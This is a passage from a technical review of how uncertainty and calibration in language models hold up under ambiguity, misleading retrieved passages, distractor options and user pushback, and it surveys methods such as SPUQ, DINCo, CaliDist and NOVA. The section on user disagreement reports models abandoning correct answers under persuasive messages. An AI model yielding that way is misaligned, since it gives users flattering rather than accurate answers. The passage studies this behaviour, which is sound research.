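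Results varied widely between models. When questions had several valid answers, the ratio for semantic entropy fell by 0.506 in Llama 3.3 70B, which accounts for more than 60% of the average drop, but rose by 0.029 in Llama 3.1 8B. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it, while a larger model has learned several and varies its answers. For GPT-4.1, the ratio for stated confidence fell from 0.855 to 0.295, but both figures are imprecise because the model gave only 28 wrong answers to the single-answer questions and 44 to those with several.

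The researchers also tested the five methods that need only text on two newer reasoning models. For GPT-5.4, the ratio for stated confidence was 0.625 with one answer, 0.475 with several and 0.577 with underspecified questions mixed in. For GPT-5.6, the ratios were 0.478, 0.209 and 0.387.

When a question has several valid answers, as in the example of naming a composite number, measured uncertainty rises because the model's probability is split among them. A model that knows four good answers and is equally likely to give each has a semantic entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, the same as a model guessing evenly among four candidates of which only one is right. This split explains why token probabilities and agreement fell, but not why stated confidence fell the most, since for that measure the model is asked only whether one particular answer is correct.

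Goloburda and colleagues conclude that ambiguity, by contrast, "deflates" uncertainty. This happens because models rarely ask about missing details. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%. If a model always takes "that region" to mean Punjab, its answers agree with each other and their token probabilities are high, even though the user may have meant somewhere else.

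They reach that conclusion because uncertainty was lower on underspecified questions than on clear questions that the model got wrong. GPT-4.1 was still usually less confident on underspecified questions than on clear questions it answered correctly, but the difference was too small to identify underspecified questions reliably. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.715 in the mixed test, which mostly reflects this difference because about 95% of the responses counted as wrong were answers to underspecified questions.

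*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), the source of Goloburda and colleagues' questions, also found that AUROC fell more for questions with several valid answers than for ambiguous ones.

### Why agreement works with one valid answer

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why entropy is a useful signal when a question has one valid answer and can fail when it has several. They call the second case ambiguity, though they exclude questions that a clarification would settle. They assume that each question has a true distribution over answers, p\*, and measure how far the model's distribution p is from it:

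error = sum of p\*(answer) × ln(p\*(answer) / p(answer))

If only one answer is right, p\* is 1 for that answer and the error is −ln p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees a large error. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers gives the right one at most 0.25, so its error is at least 1.39.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small error, because a model may be sure of a wrong answer, but a model with a low average error can't make this mistake often. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of at least 0.95 on half of all questions. Whenever that answer is wrong, the error is at least −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the average error over all questions is 0.3, such mistakes can make up at most about 10% of all questions, which is 20% of the confident half.

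Neither argument holds when a question has several valid answers. Suppose a model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* gives "Elsa" and "Anna" 0.5 each. The error is 0 if the true distribution is also even, but 0.69 if "Anna" is the only right answer. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can tell the cases apart. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers.

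They then tested six models, measuring how often the question with the higher uncertainty score in a pair also had the larger error, where chance is 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on one set of questions with several valid answers and between 0.57 and 0.67 on another. The proof doesn't cover probes, which use activations instead of answer probabilities, but the scores of linear probes also dropped, from 0.65–0.75 on TriviaQA to 0.56–0.65 on the other two sets.

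These scores exaggerate the problem for anyone who only wants right answers. The researchers estimated p\* from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact, which gave "Elsa" 0.67 and "Anna" 0.33. A model that always answered "Elsa" would have infinite error by this measure, even though it would always be right and a confidence of 1 would be perfectly calibrated. Goloburda and colleagues judged answers by correctness instead, and most methods kept a good part of their ranking ability. The proof's main point still holds for correctness, because a model that splits evenly between two answers may know that both are valid or may be guessing between a right one and a wrong one.

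Even the standard clean benchmarks contain some ambiguity. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, used a language model to label TriviaQA questions, and it classed about 16% as ambiguous. They found that uncertainty predicted errors better on unambiguous questions, and that adding information about ambiguity could raise the prediction rejection ratio by more than 0.10. However, ambiguity is hard to detect automatically. For Llama 3.1 8B, activations identified ambiguous questions in one dataset with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but on TriviaQA no single signal exceeded 0.57.

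### Which disturbances matter, and what remains untested

One or two typos and small changes to the instructions seem mostly harmless when confidence is used to rank answers. The ranking gets much worse when questions have several valid answers or lack details, and a confidence threshold can fail badly when the questions come from a new source. A developer with limited time should first check that the calibration questions resemble the users' questions and that those questions have one answer. Spelling is a lower priority unless software acts on the confidence value itself, in which case Brom and Weigang's result is a reason to include mistyped questions in the calibration set.

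The main gap is that none of these studies measured a chatbot's ECE on the same questions with and without typos. The three main studies also did not measure calibration after rewording the question itself.

The tested models are also older than current ones. Bakman and colleagues' two models date from 2024, and only five of Goloburda and colleagues' 16 methods have results for models as recent as GPT-5.6. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes on mistyped questions, which would leave less room for miscalibration. Questions with several valid answers could become a bigger problem, because a model that can produce more of those answers has more ways to answer inconsistently. In Goloburda and colleagues' main test, ranking performance fell most in the two most accurate models.

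## Irrelevant and misleading text in the prompt

Many chatbots search the web or a company's documents before they answer and put the passages they find into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The passages often help, but some are off topic or wrong, and they can affect the model's confidence as well as its answer.

### Retrieved passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters three Wikipedia passages per question and asked them to state their confidence. Averaged over four sets of questions, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and which of two search methods was used. It was lowest on yes-or-no questions, at 0.17 to 0.27. The models might have been just as overconfident without the passages, so these figures do not show that the passages caused the overconfidence.

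Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause with a controlled experiment. They gave two of the models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two more passages written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contradictory passages raised ECE the most, by 31.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% in a DeepSeek model, although it is unclear from the paper's main text whether these are relative increases or percentage points. Average confidence hardly changed, so the models presumably gave more wrong answers with about the same confidence as before.

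Irrelevant passages raised ECE less, but they made the models more confident and lowered AUROC by 8.6% and 15.7%. The passage with the right answer was still in the prompt, so the extra text alone seems to have raised the models' confidence.

The contradictory passages outnumbered the correct one two to one, so a model that sided with the majority would often be wrong. A Wikipedia search would rarely return two false passages out of three, so the experiment is a stress test, and its figures don't estimate how much harm ordinary searches do.

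Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should behave:

1. **Conflict independence.** If the passages contradict each other, give the answer and confidence that the question alone would produce.
2. **Noise invariance.** Ignore irrelevant passages, so that removing them would change neither the answer nor the confidence.
3. **Parametric fallback.** If no passage helps, rely on what the model learned in training.

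The first rule does not follow from calibration, though the second is hard to dispute. Suppose a model has learned nothing about when a bridge opened, and one passage in the prompt gives 1932 while another gives 1936. Under the first rule, its confidence in either year should be close to 0. But if one of the two passages is always right, as in the researchers' training data, choosing between the years at random would be right half the time, so the calibrated confidence would be 0.5.

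To teach the models the rules, the researchers combined questions from HotpotQA with good, contradictory and irrelevant passages. Each model wrote several responses to each question. In each response, it judged every passage and the group as a whole, answered the question, and stated its confidence. For each question, the researchers kept the responses that judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, then chose the one with the lowest Brier score. They then fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own responses.

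The table gives averages over the four models and four question sets. The prepared passages resemble those used in training, while the others come from a real search.

| Method | Prepared passages: ECE | Prepared passages: AUROC | Real search: ECE | Real search: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Prompt that includes the rules | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
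| Fine-tuning on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| NOVA | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

About half the reduction in ECE came from putting the rules in the prompt, but only NOVA improved the ranking of right and wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the same answers and confidence figures without the reasoning did not help on average, so the written judgements of the passages seem to matter. NOVA also worked with real search results, which it had not seen in training. Still, an ECE of 0.30 is far too high to treat the stated confidence as a probability.

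### Wrong answer options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested six models on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, once without options and once with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini. The last column of the table, calculated from Chhikara's counts, gives the share of originally right answers that became wrong when the options appeared.

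| Model | Accuracy: no options | Accuracy: options | ECE: no options | ECE: options | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 73% | 0.45 | 0.04 | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 65% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 47% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 46% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 29% |

Adding answer options has two effects that this experiment cannot fully separate. It makes the question easier, because the right answer is listed and a blind guess is right 25% of the time, but the wrong options may also mislead the model. The first effect was much larger and explains most of the improvement in ECE. Accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points and ECE fell by about as much, so average confidence probably stayed near 0.8 in both conditions. The easier questions justified more of that confidence, but the models were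 not much better at recognizing their own errors.

Chhikara concludes that larger models are more prone to distraction, because 8% of the answers that changed in GPT-4o got worse, compared with 4% to 6% in the other models. But that share depends on how many answers improved, and the small models had far more wrong answers to improve. The small models lost about three times as large a share of their initially correct answers as GPT-4o did, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A cleaner test of distraction would mention only wrong answers and still let the model answer freely.

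### A user who disagrees

A user's objection to an answer also becomes part of the prompt. *BASIL* (2025) argues that a user's belief can be evidence, so a model that changes its confidence in response isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Among 100 answers, they object to 12 wrong and 8 right ones, so the model's confidence in an answer that draws an objection should fall from 0.8 to 0.4. If users object to every answer, an objection carries no information about whether the answer is right, and confidence should stay at 0.8. The right confidence after an objection therefore depends on who is objecting, and in most experiments, objections follow right and wrong answers alike.

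Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, replied to each answer with a randomly chosen persuasive message. They measured confidence as length-normalized token probability. After one such message, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.06 to 0.26 on TriviaQA, from 0.07 to 0.22 on SciQ and from 0.24 to 0.35 on Natural Questions. The model abandoned right answers much more often than it corrected wrong ones. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

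Another result in the paper suggests leaving out the user's message when computing the probability of the second answer. When Zhang and colleagues computed it after the original question alone, Llama's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.08 instead of 0.26. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that an answer's token probability depends heavily on the text before it. A persuasive case for a wrong answer makes that answer a likely continuation.

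The researchers' remedy, MTCal, is a probe trained to predict accuracy at each turn. It kept ECE below 0.10 for the first two answers on all three sets of questions, in all three models tested. It needs labelled conversations to train on. The researchers also drew their persuasive messages from one fixed set, so MTCal might work less well when a user makes different arguments.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separates two parts of an objection: telling the model it is wrong and suggesting another answer. For short factual questions, the suggested answer accounted for nearly all of the objection's effect, whether it was right or wrong. Tran also took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5 7B had repeated when asked again, the kind of error that agreement among samples cannot detect. Further requests corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected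 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

Tran also compared several kinds of confidence in the same conversations, and they moved in different directions. Qwen's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was steady or rising, while its token probability often rose. P(True) barely changed in most cases, but it fell by 0.85 on average when the user talked the model out of a right answer, so it did signal those errors. After one follow-up, ECE fell for stated confidence, rose for token probability and stayed about the same for P(True). Whether disagreement harms calibration therefore depends on the kind of confidence measured.

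An objection with no suggested answer can also help. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after they had answered multiple-choice questions. With at most 96 tokens to reply, Qwen3 4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers on MMLU and dropped 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43% and dropped 14%. If a is the original accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers dropped, then

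change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

With a at 0.66, this gives 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, a gain of nearly six percentage points.

Thinking longer helps a model more with multiple-choice questions than with facts it never learned, and Tran asked for brief answers. These differences may explain why Lee's and Tran's results seem to conflict.

Models sometimes dropped answers even when their initial confidence was high. Even with room for a full reply, Qwen3 4B gave up 11% of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 0.9. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models yield more often when uncertain, but sometimes yield when certain. They also yielded more to plausible suggestions and to users who seemed expert, which is partly reasonable because an expert's objection is better evidence. Neither study measured whether confidence was calibrated after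 the objection.

People can also write misleading text on purpose. Obadinma and Zhu showed in 2025 that deliberately altered prompts can lower a model's stated confidence and change its answers.

### Longer conversations

A conversation can also affect confidence when nobody disagrees. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models guess a secret object or city as hints accumulated. Confidence should rise with each useful hint, but not just because the conversation is longer. To separate the effect of hints from the effect of length, the researchers sometimes replaced a hint with filler, such as a question about whether the hint was valid and the answer "Yes".

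In the city game, filler raised the average P(True) of Qwen2.5 72B from 0.52 to 0.67 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.74 to 0.85, but hardly changed that of Llama 3.1 70B. In the object game, filler lowered P(True) on average.

The researchers' alternative, P(Sufficient), is the model's confidence that the hints so far are enough to show that its answer is the only possible one. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, averaged over the stages of the conversation, was 0.05 with P(Sufficient) and 0.80 with P(True). For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 0.28 and 0.58. Filler lowered P(Sufficient) in most cases. It would have had no effect if confidence depended only on information, but a drop in confidence is a safer error than a rise.

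P(Sufficient) is the probability that the hints are enough to determine the answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. If the hints left two possible cities and one was far more likely, a calibrated confidence in that city would be high, even though the hints would not be sufficient. The measure suits games in which early guesses are nearly always wrong, but it would probably be too low for questions on which an educated guess is usually right.

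### Rewording and rival answers as sources of confidence

Some researchers alter a prompt deliberately to find out how far to trust the answer to the original. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, ask the question once, ask several altered versions, and measure how closely the other answers match the first:

confidence = sum of (similarity to the first answer × weight) / sum of weights

Rewordings closer to the original question get more weight. In one example, GPT-3 wrongly answered "No", with a probability of 0.92, when asked whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Two of the four rewordings produced "Yes" and two produced "No", so the confidence was 0.50.

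SPUQ cut ECE by about half on average compared with earlier methods, across five OpenAI and Google models that are now several generations old. Some of the gain came from a higher sampling temperature, which any method based on agreement could use. In separate tests on GPT-3.5, described earlier, rewording the question ranked answers no better than repeating it. Rewording may therefore help mainly by reducing overconfidence.

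Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, make use of a model's willingness to accept whatever claim it is shown. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to his being born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to 1990. Their method, DINCo, has the model invent rival answers, rates each in a separate prompt and divides by the total:

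normalized confidence = confidence in the answer / total confidence in all the answers

If the answer has a confidence of 0.6 and two alternatives have 0.6 and 0.3, the normalized confidence is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. The method leaves the original confidence unchanged when the total is below 1, and gives less weight to alternatives that overlap with each other or do not contradict the answer. It then averages the result with the self-consistency score.

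Separate prompts are essential because a model that sees all the rival answers together can make its confidences add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which would hide the inconsistency. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B's total tended to be higher when its answer was wrong, which supports the idea. The table gives that model's results.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 |
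| P(True), normalized | 0.171 | 0.853 |
| DINCo | 0.097 | 0.879 |

DINCo improved both calibration and ranking, and self-consistency did not match it even with 100 samples. The version that needs only text was weaker. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, its ECE was better than self-consistency's (0.161 against 0.220), but its AUROC was lower (0.605 against 0.750). Normalizing cannot help when a model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer and very little to every alternative, because the total confidence then stays near 1.

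### CaliDist

CaliDist, the method that Jawad and Caragea proposed, uses misleading text instead of neutral rewording. It is designed for classification. After recording the model's choice and confidence, it adds a distractor for each label the model did not choose, such as a statement that Wikipedia gives that label as the answer. With k distractors, it computes two quantities:

prediction instability = (1/k) × sum of the model's confidence in each answer that differs from the original

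confidence instability = |original confidence − average confidence with distractors|

Suppose a model chooses "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.95. With one distractor it keeps that answer at 0.85, and with another it switches to "neutral" at 0.65. Prediction instability is 0.65 / 2 = 0.325. The average confidence with distractors is 0.75, so confidence instability is 0.20. The two combine into a reliability score:

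reliability = (1 − prediction instability) / confidence instability

This gives 0.675 / 0.20 = 3.4. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The method then rescales reliability to a range from 0 to 10, written λ, and computes

final confidence = original confidence × 1 / (1 + exp(−β(λ − α)))

CaliDist fits α and β on 200 labelled examples, using a step adapted from Platt scaling. If λ is 4, α is 3 and β is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.62 and the final confidence is 0.59. The multiplier is always below 1, so the method can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

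The reliability formula can rate an answer that always switches as more reliable than one that never changes. If an answer never changes but its average confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.90, its raw score is 1 / 0.05 = 20. If another answer switches under every distractor but its average confidence falls only from 0.950 to 0.949, its raw score is 0.051 / 0.001 = 51. The problem is worse with stated confidence, because models often repeat the same round number, which makes the denominator almost zero. This may be one reason why CaliDist barely improved the stated confidence of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

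Jawad and Caragea report that CaliDist reduced average ECE from 23% to 7% across seven classification benchmarks and six models, although the two commercial models ran on only three of the benchmarks. Part of that reduction probably comes from the 200 labelled examples rather than the distractors. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, isotonic regression with the same 200 examples gave Llama 3.1 8B an ECE of 3.3%, compared with 2.8% for CaliDist. On a paraphrase-recognition test, the figures were 4.3% and 2.5%.

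AUROC is better evidence that the distractors help, because the labelled examples alone would do little to raise it. For Qwen3 8B, it rose on all four benchmarks reported, for example from 0.70 to 0.78 on common-sense questions, so answers the model kept despite the distractors were more likely to be right.

CaliDist also had a lower ECE than SPUQ in every comparison, but SPUQ used far fewer labels. The results list identical SPUQ scores for two models on one benchmark, which looks like a copying error.

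### Altered prompts as information and as a test

Altering a prompt can provide information about the original question or test whether confidence stays reliable when a user's own prompt is misleading. Evaluations of these two uses score different answers.

| Method | Answers whose calibration was measured | Role of the altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | Answers to the original question | Information |
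| DINCo | Answers to the original question | Information |
| CaliDist | Answers to the original question | Information |
| NOVA | Answers given after reading mixed passages | Test |
| MTCal | Answers before and after persuasion | Test |
| P(Sufficient) | Guesses after hints or filler | Test |

Success with SPUQ, DINCo or CaliDist shows that instability helps to predict errors on clean questions, but not that the method stays calibrated when the question comes with misleading text. Suppose a user has already persuaded a model to choose the wrong label, "neutral". CaliDist would add distractors for the other labels. If the model still chose "neutral" because of the user's argument, the answer would look stable and keep a high confidence. If the model switched easily, CaliDist would correctly lower the confidence. The evaluation of CaliDist does not establish which happens more often.

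Conversely, NOVA's results with mixed passages don't establish how well its confidence works on a bare question, since a model could learn to report low confidence when passages are bad but not when it lacks the relevant fact. MTCal is the only method in the table with results for both situations, because its evaluation includes the first answer, before anyone objects. On TriviaQA, its ECE for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.050 for first answers and 0.023 after persuasion.

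Part of the missing test could be done without running the model again. CaliDist already collects the model's answer and confidence for every distracted prompt to compute its two instabilities, and the correct label is known. Comparing those answers and confidences with the labels would show how well calibrated the model's uncorrected confidence remains under distraction. Testing CaliDist's corrected confidence would take more work, because the method would have to treat each distracted prompt as the original and add further distractors to it.
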